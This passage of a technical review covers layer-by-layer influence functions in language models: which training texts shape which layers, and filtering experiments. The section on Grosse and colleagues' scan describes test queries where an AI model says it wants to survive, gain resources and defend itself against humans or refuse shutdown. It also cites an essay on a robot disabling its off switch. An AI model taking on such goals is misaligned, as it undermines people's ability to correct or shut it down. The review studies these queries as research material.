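The results so far split the scores of the same passages across layers. Grosse and colleagues also ranked passages using only the terms from the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. To save computation, they ranked only the 10,000 passages with the highest total scores for each query. They report that the middle third tends to give the most abstract matches, and show the top passage from each third for two queries.

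The first query asks the model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index".

- **Upper third:** an explanation of retail inflation in India, which introduces the country's Consumer Price Index and lists four versions of it.
- **Middle third:** part of a slideshow on economic indicators, including the trade deficit, personal income, consumer confidence and house prices. The phrase "Consumer Price Index" does not appear.
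- **Lower third:** a report on US inflation for July 2018, based on that month's Consumer Price Index.

In the second query, a person asks an AI assistant about its goals. The assistant replies that it wants to become "super intelligent" and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive", and that it will defend itself against humans.

- **Upper third:** a passage on management, about companies that learn fast enough "to survive and thrive" in a changing market.
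- **Middle third:** an essay on AI risk, which argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead.
- **Lower third:** a mixture of fragments about fake video, state surveillance and the future of the human body.

The management passage is the most striking of the six. It shares almost nothing with the query except one phrase, and its place at the top of the upper-layer ranking would be hard to explain without that phrase. The essay on AI risk just as clearly matches the query's subject.

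The other passages fit the pattern less well. The slideshow lacks the exact phrase but contains "Consumer Confidence" and "Home Price Index", which together include all three words of the answer. The essay on AI risk repeatedly uses "super intelligent", as the completion does. One fragment in the lower-third passage is fairly close to the query's theme. It describes an AI that a regime trained to eliminate threats and that ends up replacing the regime's leaders.

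It's also unclear whether the slideshow is a more abstract match for the inflation query or just a less relevant one, since either of the other two passages would better explain how inflation is measured. This query's influence is concentrated in the upper layers, so a ranking based on the middle third uses a comparatively minor part of the score. When Grosse and colleagues used the whole network, the passage they show for this query contained the sentence "Inflation is most commonly measured using the Consumer Price Index", followed by an alternative index.

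For the superintelligence query, however, the top passage for the middle third of the layers is the same essay shown for the whole network. Ranking by the middle layers alone did not find an abstract match that the whole-network ranking had missed, although ranking by the outer layers alone did find matches that were more literal.

### Two findings about language

Grosse and colleagues also report two results that involve more than one language. Neither tests whether knowledge passes between languages through the middle layers, though the two together can easily be read that way.

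English passages had more influence on Korean and Turkish queries as model size increased. For each of the four models, the researchers took the ten most influential English passages for two English queries, one about the assistant's refusal to be shut down and one about the composition of water. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and scored the same passages again. On the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse describes the influence at 52 billion parameters as equally strong across languages and within English.

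These scores are totals that Grosse and colleagues did not split by layer, so they don't show where in the network the English passages affect the Korean replies. The growth with model size is expected given the passages involved. For the shutdown query, the smallest model's top passages share English phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", and that overlap disappears in translation. The largest model's top passages are about loneliness and survival, which a Korean reply can also be about.

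The second result, which is broken down by layer, comes from a query that asks for a Mandarin translation of an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog. Influence for this query is concentrated in the middle layers. However, its top 100 passages are mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations, which are examples of the task itself. The Korean and Turkish test examined whether text in one language affects replies in another, and the frisbee query involves hardly any passages in only one language.

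One of these bilingual passages, lightly edited, scored 0.116 with each English sentence before its Mandarin translation and 0.030 with the order reversed. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Most of the influence therefore depends on English coming before Mandarin, as it does in the query. This could be because the model learned to translate in one direction, or because the passage and the query share a layout. The concentration of influence in the middle layers is compatible with both explanations.

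Testing the combined claim would require splitting the Korean and Turkish scores by layer. This would take little compute, because it involves only ten passages per query and EK-FAC already produces the necessary terms. Anthropic's summary of the study covers the cross-lingual test under model size and the layer patterns under a separate heading.

### Why outer layers might match words

There is a simple reason to expect word matches in the outer layers. An MLP weight's gradient is the product of an input activation and an output gradient. Take one token position in the query and one in the training passage. With K-FAC and no damping, their contribution to a layer term is

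$$\big(a^\top \mathbf{A}^{-1} a'\big)\,\big(g^\top \mathbf{S}^{-1} g'\big),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the layer's inputs at the two positions, and $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the log-probability with respect to its outputs. The layer term is the sum over all pairs of positions. EK-FAC and damping complicate the formula, but the gradients keep the same two ingredients. A pair of positions contributes a lot when the layer receives similar inputs at both and when similar changes to its outputs would improve both predictions.

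Near the bottom of the network, a layer's inputs depend heavily on the current token, so two texts with the same words will have similar inputs there. Near the top, the output gradients depend heavily on the next token, so two texts that continue with the same words will have similar gradients. By the middle layers, the network has combined information from many tokens but does not yet have to produce an exact word. Even a calculation that only measured how similar two texts are at each layer should therefore produce literal matches at both ends and looser ones in the middle.

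Grosse and colleagues explain another finding in a similar way. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored made-up training sentences for their influence on the model's completion of it. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its score as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference. They propose that the network's lower layers represent words it has already read, while its upper layers formulate the words it is about to predict. A sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would then update the lower layers' representation of the name, which does not help the upper layers produce it.

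Grosse says in the talk that the original study did not check this finding by retraining, but that other researchers later fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and found that it did no better than chance on the reverse order. This is good evidence that the total influence scores reflected a real limit on what the model learns. It is much weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of layers, because the experiment measured only the model's outputs, and any explanation of the failure would predict the same result.

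### Weaknesses in the design

The published layer-restricted rankings include only the 10,000 passages with the highest total scores, out of at least 10 million (the top 0.1 percent or less). They can therefore leave out passages that score highly in the middle layers. Suppose the cutoff is a total score of 0.02. A passage with a middle-layer term of 0.05 and an upper-layer term of −0.04 has a total of 0.01, so it would be excluded from the middle-layer ranking, even though it might have come first.

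Selecting passages by total score also makes individual passages look more specialised than they are. A passage with a weak upper-layer term must have a strong term elsewhere to make the list. Some passages would then appear to act mainly through the middle layers and others mainly through the upper ones, even if the terms were unrelated in the training data as a whole. This is a reason not to read much into a single passage's profile, though it would not explain why quotations and mathematics differ on average.

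When choosing passages to display, Grosse and colleagues also filtered out those whose influence came from very few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. They divided the square root of the sum of squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values, and marked a passage as spurious if the result was above two thirds. Two tokens with equal scores and no others give 0.71, while three give 0.58, so the rule catches passages that depend on about two tokens or fewer. They say it is unknown whether such passages are errors or genuine influence. If the influence is genuine, and such passages are more common in the outer layers, the printed examples understate how literal those layers' matches are.

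Grosse and colleagues judged how abstract each third's top passages were by reading them. Crowdworkers summarised the top few passages for seven queries and explained how they related to the query, but those passages were ranked separately for each model size, not for each third of the layers. Counting shared words in each third's top passages would have been a simple check. The researchers report no such count for the layers, though they do report one comparing EK-FAC with plain gradient dot products on the 810-million-parameter model. For the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained at least one of three key terms, compared with 10 of the top 50 for dot products.

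Someone who reads a high-scoring passage and sees that it is relevant can easily credit its influence to the wrong feature. *Under the Influence* tested influence scores on small GPT-2-style models. The researchers removed every training sentence with a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores for the original model ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the chosen property.

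Format is one feature that readers may overlook. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice, and structured data. Across eight models, the average cosine similarity between gradients, corrected for noise, was near 0.4 when two datasets shared a type of format but not a subject, and near zero when they shared the questions but not the type of format.

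Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples, used no curvature matrix, and did not separate the layers. They say that Grosse and colleagues' work on pretraining documents concerns something different. But several of the queries with influence in the middle layers contain worked solutions, program code, or alternating English and Mandarin, which all have a distinctive layout. A layer that responded only to layout would also rank worked solutions highly for a mathematics query, and a reader would probably describe the match as mathematical reasoning. Changing the layout of the same passages and scoring them again would help distinguish a response to layout from a response to mathematical reasoning.

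Leaving out the attention weights limits the claim about location more directly. Attention moves information between tokens, so it is a likely place for a training example to affect copying, translation, and other tasks that relate one part of a text to another. Grosse and colleagues accept that they probably missed some influence by omitting it. A middle-layer peak means that the middle layers have the largest share of the MLP influence, and adding attention could move that peak. The 52-billion-parameter model also required a memory-saving split of each layer's curvature, which Grosse and colleagues tested on the 810-million-parameter model. Total scores for five queries stayed close to those from full EK-FAC, but the test did not measure how much the layer terms changed.

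Finally, no one retrained a model to check which layers a passage acts through. If a passage on AI risk has its effect in the middle layers, then freezing those layers during training should remove most of that effect, and freezing the upper layers should remove much less. The scan only observed finished networks, and its strongest evidence is that the layers rank passages differently.

### Scans by layer since 2023

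No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the scan on another large language model, ranking passages for each layer and comparing how abstract they are. In early 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the influence of training data on a model's internal components as "largely unexplored". Some researchers have meanwhile assumed that layers differ. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces harmful or false replies to training examples. It cites other work for the view that layers specialise in different levels of abstraction, and gives this as a reason to pick the most informative layer for its analysis.

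*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) compares influence rankings across the layers of two smaller models, RoBERTa-Large and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, to measure how well each layer separates corrupted training examples from clean ones. In RoBERTa-Large the gap between them was widest in the last layers, and in Qwen-2.5 the corrupted examples ranked lowest in layers 15 to 20. The rankings depend on the layer in these models too, but they don't show whether middle layers rank abstract matches higher.

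The closest multilingual study is *Copy First, Translate Later* by Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026). They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers on nine languages, saved 200 checkpoints, and tested it on translating single words. Early in training, the model often copied a word from the prompt instead of translating it. To find the parameters involved, they used ExPLAIND, a method that follows the course of training to divide the model's loss among training examples and parameters. They simulated adding text paired with its translation, and compared its influence on wrongly copied words and on correct translations.

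The influence that most promoted copying passed through layers 0 to 2, specifically through the attention value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on. Later in training, the influence that most suppressed copying passed through layers 6 to 9. Körner and colleagues tested these findings by changing the weights. Doubling the value matrices in layers 0 to 2 almost tripled copying in the final model. Halving them reduced copying of the word to be translated and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. The test of layers 6 to 9 was less clear, because doubling and halving the weights both made the model copy more words from the examples in the prompt.

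Copying is a very literal behaviour, so its link to the lowest layers loosely agrees with the earlier scan. However, copying depends on attention weights, which Grosse and colleagues excluded. A second method also pointed to higher layers. When Körner and colleagues converted the network's intermediate states directly into word predictions, the preference for copying rose most clearly between layers 7 and 8 and between layers 12 and 13, the latter in the middle of the network.

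Körner and colleagues use an experiment that did not involve influence scores to argue that the middle layers matter for translation. Following earlier research and their own analysis of intermediate states, they treated layers 10 to 15 as a block. They took this block from earlier checkpoints and combined it with the lower and upper layers of the final model. With a block from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90 percent of the final model's translation accuracy. The intact model reached that level much later in training. They also caution that ExPLAIND does not show what would happen if someone changed the training data.

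## Filtering and retraining experiments that compare layers

Researchers also compare layers through retraining experiments. They rank the training examples by one layer's gradients, remove or keep the examples at one end of the ranking, retrain the model, and measure the change. These experiments show which layers are useful for choosing data. They are much weaker evidence of where in the network the data have their effect, although many people interpret them that way.

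### The last layer on its own

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether the last layer, the usual choice for saving computation, was enough. They measured how strongly a network memorises an image, meaning how much more often it labels the image correctly when the image is in its training set than when it isn't. They trained 4,000 copies of an image classifier called ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a random 70 percent of the images for each copy. They then tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster, in which they trained one network on all the images, froze everything below the last layer, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset.

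The full networks gave 18,099 images a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 38 for the shortcut. The shortcut also found 457 pairs in which a training image strongly affected a test image. In most of these pairs the two images had no visual similarity, while those in the full networks' pairs usually looked alike.

The frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those that a given subset left out. The retrained last layers reached 75.8 percent accuracy on test images, compared with 75.9 percent for the network trained on everything and 72.3 percent for the full networks trained on 70 percent of the data. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer.

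The shortcut of retraining only the last layer measures an example's effect when the other layers are fixed, which is what a last-layer influence term is meant to predict. That effect can be close to zero even for an example that matters a great deal to the whole network.

### Cancellation and the case for the first layer

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) gave a different reason to avoid the last layer. The paper used TracIn, which multiplies gradients without a curvature matrix. TracIn can give large scores through a weight that training hardly moves. Suppose one training example has a gradient of 1 for a weight and another has −0.9. Their updates to the weight nearly cancel, but TracIn still gives each a large score through it.

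Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect and measure it with a ratio. For a group of weights $W$ and saved checkpoints $c$ with step size $\eta_c$,

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \,\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta_c) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}.$$

The numerator sums the gradient magnitudes of all training examples, and the denominator sums the distances the weights moved between checkpoints. For the two examples above, with a single step of size 1, the ratio is $1.9/0.1 = 19$.

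Biases, the constants a network adds to its units' inputs, are an extreme case because nearly every example pulls on them. In a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four categories, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embedding layer were biases. The training examples pulled slightly more in total on the biases than on all the other weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far. The cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights.

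Yeh and colleagues used a deletion test to see whether cancellation makes scores worse. For each test example, they removed the $k$ training examples with the most helpful scores, retrained, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class, which should fall. They then did the same with the most harmful examples, which should make the probability rise. They averaged the changes over several values of $k$. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved both results, increasing the average fall from 0.036 to 0.065 and the average rise from 0.011 to 0.046.

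They also ran the test for each layer of the news classifier, without biases. In the table, gradient similarity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two different examples.

| Layer used for TracIn | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
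| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | not reported | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two lower layers did better on the deletion test and had less cancellation. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to "shared logic" in later layers, where many different examples activate the same features, so their gradients overlap.

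They therefore proposed computing influence from the word embeddings alone. A training example has a nonzero gradient for a word's embedding only if it contains that word, so the score becomes a short sum over the words that the training example $z$ and the query $z_q$ share:

$$\sum_{w \,\in\, z \,\cap\, z_q} \nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}(z) \cdot \nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}(z_q).$$

Comparing embedding gradients does more than match words, because the gradient for an embedding passes back through every layer above it and so depends on how the network used the word. In one illustration, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentence pairs that used it to negate a liking for something. The similarity was −0.05 when the second pair used it in the phrase "not only". Sentences with no ordinary words in common still share the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and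 the gradients for those tokens can reflect the meaning of the whole sentence.

On BERT, an early transformer that classifies text, influence scores from the embeddings were far better at identifying influential training examples than scores from the last layer. One task was to detect toxic comments, with 50,000 training comments and 40 test comments. Yeh and colleagues used each layer's scores to rank the training comments, removed between 10 and 100 at a time, and retrained ten times for each number. Removing the most helpful comments lowered the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.100 with the embedding scores and 0.013 with the last-layer scores. Removing the most harmful comments raised it by an average of 0.149 with the embedding scores and 0.023 with the last-layer scores.

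A score based on word overlap also beat the last layer on toxic comments, which suggests that literal matches account for some of the gain. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the overlap score had almost no effect and a version of the embedding score still worked well.

For BERT, Yeh and colleagues compared only the two ends of the network, so their title does not apply to the layers in between. They also caution that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

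### Filtering mislabelled data by layer

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra also tested the layers in between. They used eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection and four models: RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20 percent of the labels. They fine-tuned the model on this noisy data and scored each training example for its influence on 500 validation examples. They then removed the 30 percent with the lowest scores, retrained from the same starting point, and measured accuracy on 500 test examples. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

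Vitel and Chhabra trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. They placed these pairs beside the query and value matrices of every attention block. The MLP weights stayed fixed and were not scored, so their layer groups cover different parameters from those Grosse and colleagues scanned.

The experiments compared the word embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head, which turns the network's final state into a label. The three main methods for computing influence were TracIn at one checkpoint, the cosine similarity between gradients (which ignores their size), and DataInf. DataInf approximates each layer's inverse curvature by inverting a separate matrix for each training example and averaging the results.

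The table gives win rates for two of the models. A win rate is how often filtering with one group led to higher accuracy than filtering with another, on the same task and seed.

| Group | RoBERTa, TracIn | RoBERTa, cosine | RoBERTa, DataInf | Mistral, TracIn | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.41 | not run | 0.50 | 0.58 | not run |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
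| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

On Mistral, all three methods worked best with scores from the first half of the network, and the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15 percent. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, filtering with DataInf scores from the second quarter of the network gave 82.5 percent accuracy, while scores from the head gave 76.1 percent. Removing 30 percent of the examples at random gave 76.9 percent. Removing every mislabelled example, plus enough clean ones to make up the 30 percent, gave 87.1 percent. Qwen also did best with early or middle layers.

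On RoBERTa, the best layers depend on the influence method. TracIn works best with the embeddings and generally gets worse in higher layers, while DataInf improves steadily from the first quarter of the layers to the last. Both methods scored the same examples on the same network, but TracIn has no curvature matrix and DataInf approximates one, so the treatment of curvature can reverse the ranking of the layers.

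When Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores in the usual way, no group of layers beat random removal on Llama. Mislabelled examples gathered at both ends of the rankings, so the scores ranked many of them as helpful. Some settings removed a large share of the wrong labels but led to no better accuracy than random removal, which can happen when a filter also removes clean examples that the model needs.

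Vitel and Chhabra found little support for using cancellation to choose layers. The embeddings did have the lowest cancellation ratios, as Yeh and colleagues had reported. But the correlation between the ratio and accuracy after filtering was only between −0.3 and 0.3 within each group of layers, and between −0.4 and 0.3 when calculated for each influence method instead. They did not repeat the original measurement exactly, because they estimated the ratio from one checkpoint. Following it throughout training would have taken too much computation. The deletion tests also differed, since Yeh and colleagues removed examples to change the prediction for one test example, while Vitel and Chhabra removed them to improve accuracy on a whole task.

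They also proved that weights with high cancellation can improve a score. Suppose the weight from the earlier example has a gradient of 1 for a mislabelled training example and −0.9 for a clean one, while a second weight, with little cancellation, has gradients of 1 and −0.2. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 for both weights, the second weight alone separates the two training examples by 1.2, and using both weights separates them by $1.2 + 1.9 = 3.1$. The first weight hardly moves in training because its two gradients have opposite signs and nearly cancel, but the opposite signs also make it useful for distinguishing the two examples.

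The theorem guarantees at least one such validation example, assuming that some validation examples have gradients that point the same way for both sets of weights. If the validation example's gradient for the high-cancellation weight were −1 instead, the separation would shrink to 0.7. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge such cases. Their theorem shows that cancellation doesn't always hurt, but not how often it does.

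### Averaging and voting

Ranking training examples for a whole task requires combining their scores across many validation examples and often several layers. Most researchers take the average, which lets a few very large scores decide the result. Suppose a mislabelled training example scores −1, −1 and 5 on three validation examples, and a clean one scores 0.5 on each. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the clean example looks worse, even though the mislabelled one scores lower on two of the three validation examples.

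Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. The first adds up each training example's ranks instead of its scores. In the second, each validation example votes at each layer on which training examples to remove, giving $k$ votes to the one with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The table shows how voting affected TracIn's results on Mistral.

| Group | QNLI accuracy, averaging | QNLI accuracy, voting | Win rate, averaging | Win rate, voting |
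|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 79.4 | 82.2 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Layers 0–7 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Layers 8–15 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Layers 16–23 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Layers 24–31 | 73.0 | 83.3 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Classification head | 71.0 | 83.8 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

These win rates come from comparing every combination of method, layer group and way of combining scores. With voting, the head under TracIn rose from rank 12 to a tie for rank 1, and on QNLI it went from well below random removal to a tie for the best TracIn result. Since the head's gradients had not changed and it has hardly any layers to combine, almost all of the gain must come from the way voting treats validation examples. Part of the gain may come from ignoring validation examples that the model gets wrong, which both alternatives also do.

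Most of the apparent difference between layers on QNLI therefore arose because averaging distorted some layers' scores more than others. Some difference remains on other tasks. In recognising duplicate questions, TracIn with voting reached 80.3 percent using layers 0 to 7, and between 75 and 76 percent using the top half of the network and the head.

Voting did not help everywhere. It made cosine similarity worse on Mistral and often lowered accuracy on a grammatical acceptability task. Still, anyone who ranked Mistral's layers by averaged TracIn scores would have wrongly concluded that the head held little useful information about mislabelled data.

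### Splitting by parameter block

Vitel and Chhabra also divided each layer's influence among its LoRA matrices. LoRA adds a trainable product $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ to a frozen weight matrix, so adapting the query and value matrices gives four trainable matrices per layer. Scores from the value adapter's $\mathbf{B}$ matrix were consistently the best at detecting wrong labels. The 30 percent of examples with the lowest scores included the largest share of these labels, and that share peaked in the early to middle layers of the deeper models and in the later layers of the shallower ones.

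On Llama, they repeated the filtering using only this block in the two layers that detected the most noise. Cosine similarity with voting did better than random removal, with an average rank of about 7 compared with 9.4 (lower is better). But they had used the known wrong labels to pick those two layers, which they could not do with ordinary data.

In a test without wrong labels, Vitel and Chhabra used grammar and mathematics datasets in which each training example belongs to a category, and checked whether influence scores ranked examples from the query's own category first. The value $\mathbf{B}$ matrices did well here too, giving the best results in most combinations of model, method and dataset. The best layer varied but was often between 20 and 24, higher than the best layers for filtering.

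There is a simple reason why $\mathbf{B}$ might beat $\mathbf{A}$. If $a$ is the input to the adapter and $g$ is the gradient at its output, the gradients for the two matrices are

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{B}} = g\,(\mathbf{A}a)^\top, \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{A}} = (\mathbf{B}^\top g)\,a^\top .$$

LoRA normally starts with $\mathbf{B}$ at zero and $\mathbf{A}$ at random values. The gradient for $\mathbf{A}$ is therefore zero at first and stays small while $\mathbf{B}$ is small. This gives $\mathbf{B}$ a clearer signal whatever the model is learning. The initialization doesn't explain why the value adapters beat the query adapters.

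*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which used the model's own weights, found the reverse for value matrices. The researchers took 988 prompt-reply pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model, reworded each prompt, and had the model write a new reply. They then tested whether, of five candidate pairs with similar wording, the original pair had the gradient closest to the new pair's. The full gradient identified the original 21.8 percent of the time. The best type of MLP matrix averaged 25.6 percent across layers, and the value matrices averaged 19.8 percent, no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

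The layer pattern also differed, with the first and last layers doing better than the middle ones. When Hinterleitner and colleagues had another model paraphrase both the prompt and the reply, the gradients from almost every part of the network were enough to identify the original, and depth hardly mattered. Their test involved no retraining, and even the better scores for the model's own replies were only slightly above chance. But both studies compare gradients within one layer at a time, and they disagree about the middle layers and the value matrices. The parts of a network that look informative depend on the task used to judge them.

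### Choosing what to keep

The same kind of ranking can pick out good training data. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) began with the problem that slight changes to the wording or format of the validation examples could change which training examples were selected by methods that use gradients from the whole network. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, two selections based on differently worded instructions typically shared only about 23 percent of their combined examples.

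CIGA selects a layer whose gradients are large but change little under rewording. For each layer $\ell$, it computes the average gradient size $\mu_\ell$ and the spread $\sigma_\ell$ across reworded versions of the same example. After putting both on a common scale, it chooses the layer with the highest value of $\hat{\mu}_\ell - 0.7\,\hat{\sigma}_\ell$. This was always a layer near the middle, one of layers 12 to 16 out of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and one of layers 18 to 23 out of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

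Gu and colleagues then kept the 5 percent of training examples whose gradients at that layer best matched the validation examples, and fine-tuned on those. On LLaMA-2-7B, the average score over five benchmarks was 47.2 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for LESS, which uses gradients from all layers, and 45.7 percent for a random selection. On Qwen3-4B, the gain over LESS was about 0.3 points. The full version of CIGA also uses the texts' similarity in meaning and scores slightly higher. Using the top three or five layers instead of one changed the average by at most 0.22 points.

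They also selected data using every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, one at a time, and retrained for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The middle layers gave the best results. Of the retraining experiments, this one comes closest to the pattern in Grosse and colleagues' scan, where the middle layers gave the most abstract matches. Both results suggest that middle-layer gradients depend less on exact wording. However, the retraining evidence covers only one model and one benchmark, and CIGA picks its layer partly because it is insensitive to wording.

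### Using layer influence to allocate capacity

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LAYERIF*, used layer terms to judge the layers themselves. For each layer, they computed every training example's layer term for the validation loss and added up the positive ones. They took a low total as a sign that the layer was already well trained, since its share of the loss responds little to more data.

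They used these totals to divide 160 small trainable modules, called experts, among the layers of Mistral 7B. The best version of their method averaged 82.3 percent accuracy on five tasks, compared with 81.0 percent for the best fixed allocation and 80.5 percent for an equal number in every layer. They also used the totals to decide how many weights to remove from each layer when deleting half of the model's weights. Accuracy averaged 58.8 percent across three ways of choosing which weights to remove, compared with 58.5 percent when every layer lost the same share.

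These gains are small, and the interpretation behind them is inconsistent. Askari and colleagues argue that layers with low influence are well trained, but their introduction proposes preserving the better-trained layers by removing more weights from those with lower influence, which assumes the opposite.

As one check, Askari and colleagues repeated the expert allocation with TracIn in place of DataInf and compared how the two methods ranked the layers. The rank correlations on the five tasks were −0.69, −0.22, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.44, so changing the treatment of curvature can almost completely change which layers appear to matter. Askari and colleagues conclude that methods without curvature fail to capture how well a layer is trained. But they report no accuracy for the TracIn allocations, so this check can't establish which method was right.

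### Why a good detector need not be where the data act

Vitel and Chhabra kept the word embeddings frozen during fine-tuning and calculated gradients for them only to score the examples, so the mislabelled examples could not have changed the embeddings. Even so, the embeddings were the best layer group for filtering RoBERTa's data with TracIn, and they did better than the top half of the network on Mistral.

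Yeh and colleagues found a similar result. To test whether their method works without shared words, they limited the candidates to the 10% of training comments with the least word overlap and froze the embeddings during training. Removing the comments scored as most helpful using the embeddings still lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.018, compared with 0.006 using the last layer.

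A frozen layer's gradient can be used to detect influential data because it contains information from the rest of the network. The layer's input activations depend on the layers below it, and its output gradients depend on the layers above it and on how wrong the final prediction was. A mislabelled example usually produces an error in an unusual direction, which backpropagation carries down through every layer. Any layer where this error makes the gradient stand out can be used for detection.

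Conversely, mislabelled examples might do most of their damage in a layer where their gradients overlap heavily with those of clean examples, so influence scores from that layer would be poor at detecting them.

Retraining on a filtered dataset doesn't show which layers the removed examples affected, because every trainable layer learns from the new dataset. If filtering by layer 10's scores improves accuracy, those scores were good at identifying harmful examples, but the improvement may have come from any of the trainable layers. To find out where the examples act, one has to control which layers can learn from them, as Feldman and Zhang did when they froze everything below the last layer.

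## How much of the split comes from the curvature approximation

A layer's term depends on the network, on how researchers estimate the curvature matrix, and on how much damping they add. In the filtering experiments, changing from TracIn to DataInf reversed the order of RoBERTa's layers. Experiments on very small networks, where the exact matrix is available, show roughly how much each approximation matters. The effect of damping is easier to see in examples worked out by hand.

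### Adding the approximations one at a time

Hong and colleagues trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and calculated influence scores with five curvature matrices. They began with the exact Hessian and replaced it with the Gauss-Newton matrix. They then set the cross-layer curvature to zero, approximated each layer's block with EK-FAC, and replaced EK-FAC with K-FAC. The fall in LDS at each step shows how much that approximation degrades the influence scores.

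They also measured the error in the curvature itself. For an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{H}}$ and a training gradient $v$, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{H}\,\hat{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}v - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

averaged over the training gradients. If the approximation were perfect, multiplying by its inverse and then by the true Hessian would return the original gradient, and the error would be zero.

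The table shows each step's percentage share of the total curvature error and of the total loss in LDS for a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units.

| Step | Error, 10 passes | Lost LDS, 10 passes | Error, 100 passes | Lost LDS, 100 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | Lost LDS, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Dropping cross-layer curvature | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
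| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

After 1,000 passes through the data, dropping cross-layer curvature accounted for only 8 percent of the curvature error but 47 percent of the lost LDS, more than any other step. But the five matrices gave more similar results late in training, so the 47 percent is a share of a smaller total loss.

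A small curvature error can cause this much error in the influence score because the two measures weight directions differently. Suppose an approximation halves the curvature in a steep direction, where the true value is 10, and in a flat one, where it is 0.1, and the query and training gradients are both 1 in each direction. Both directions contribute equally to the curvature error. In the influence score, the steep direction's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the flat direction's rises from 10 to 20, so the flat direction causes 100 times as much error.

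Cross-layer curvature can create flat directions of this kind. In the earlier example of two layers with a shared curvature of 0.8, moving the layers by equal and opposite amounts leaves most predictions unchanged, and the curvature in that direction is 0.2. The block-diagonal approximation raises it to 1. This increase may explain Hong and colleagues' result, although they did not test whether the lost accuracy came from flat directions.

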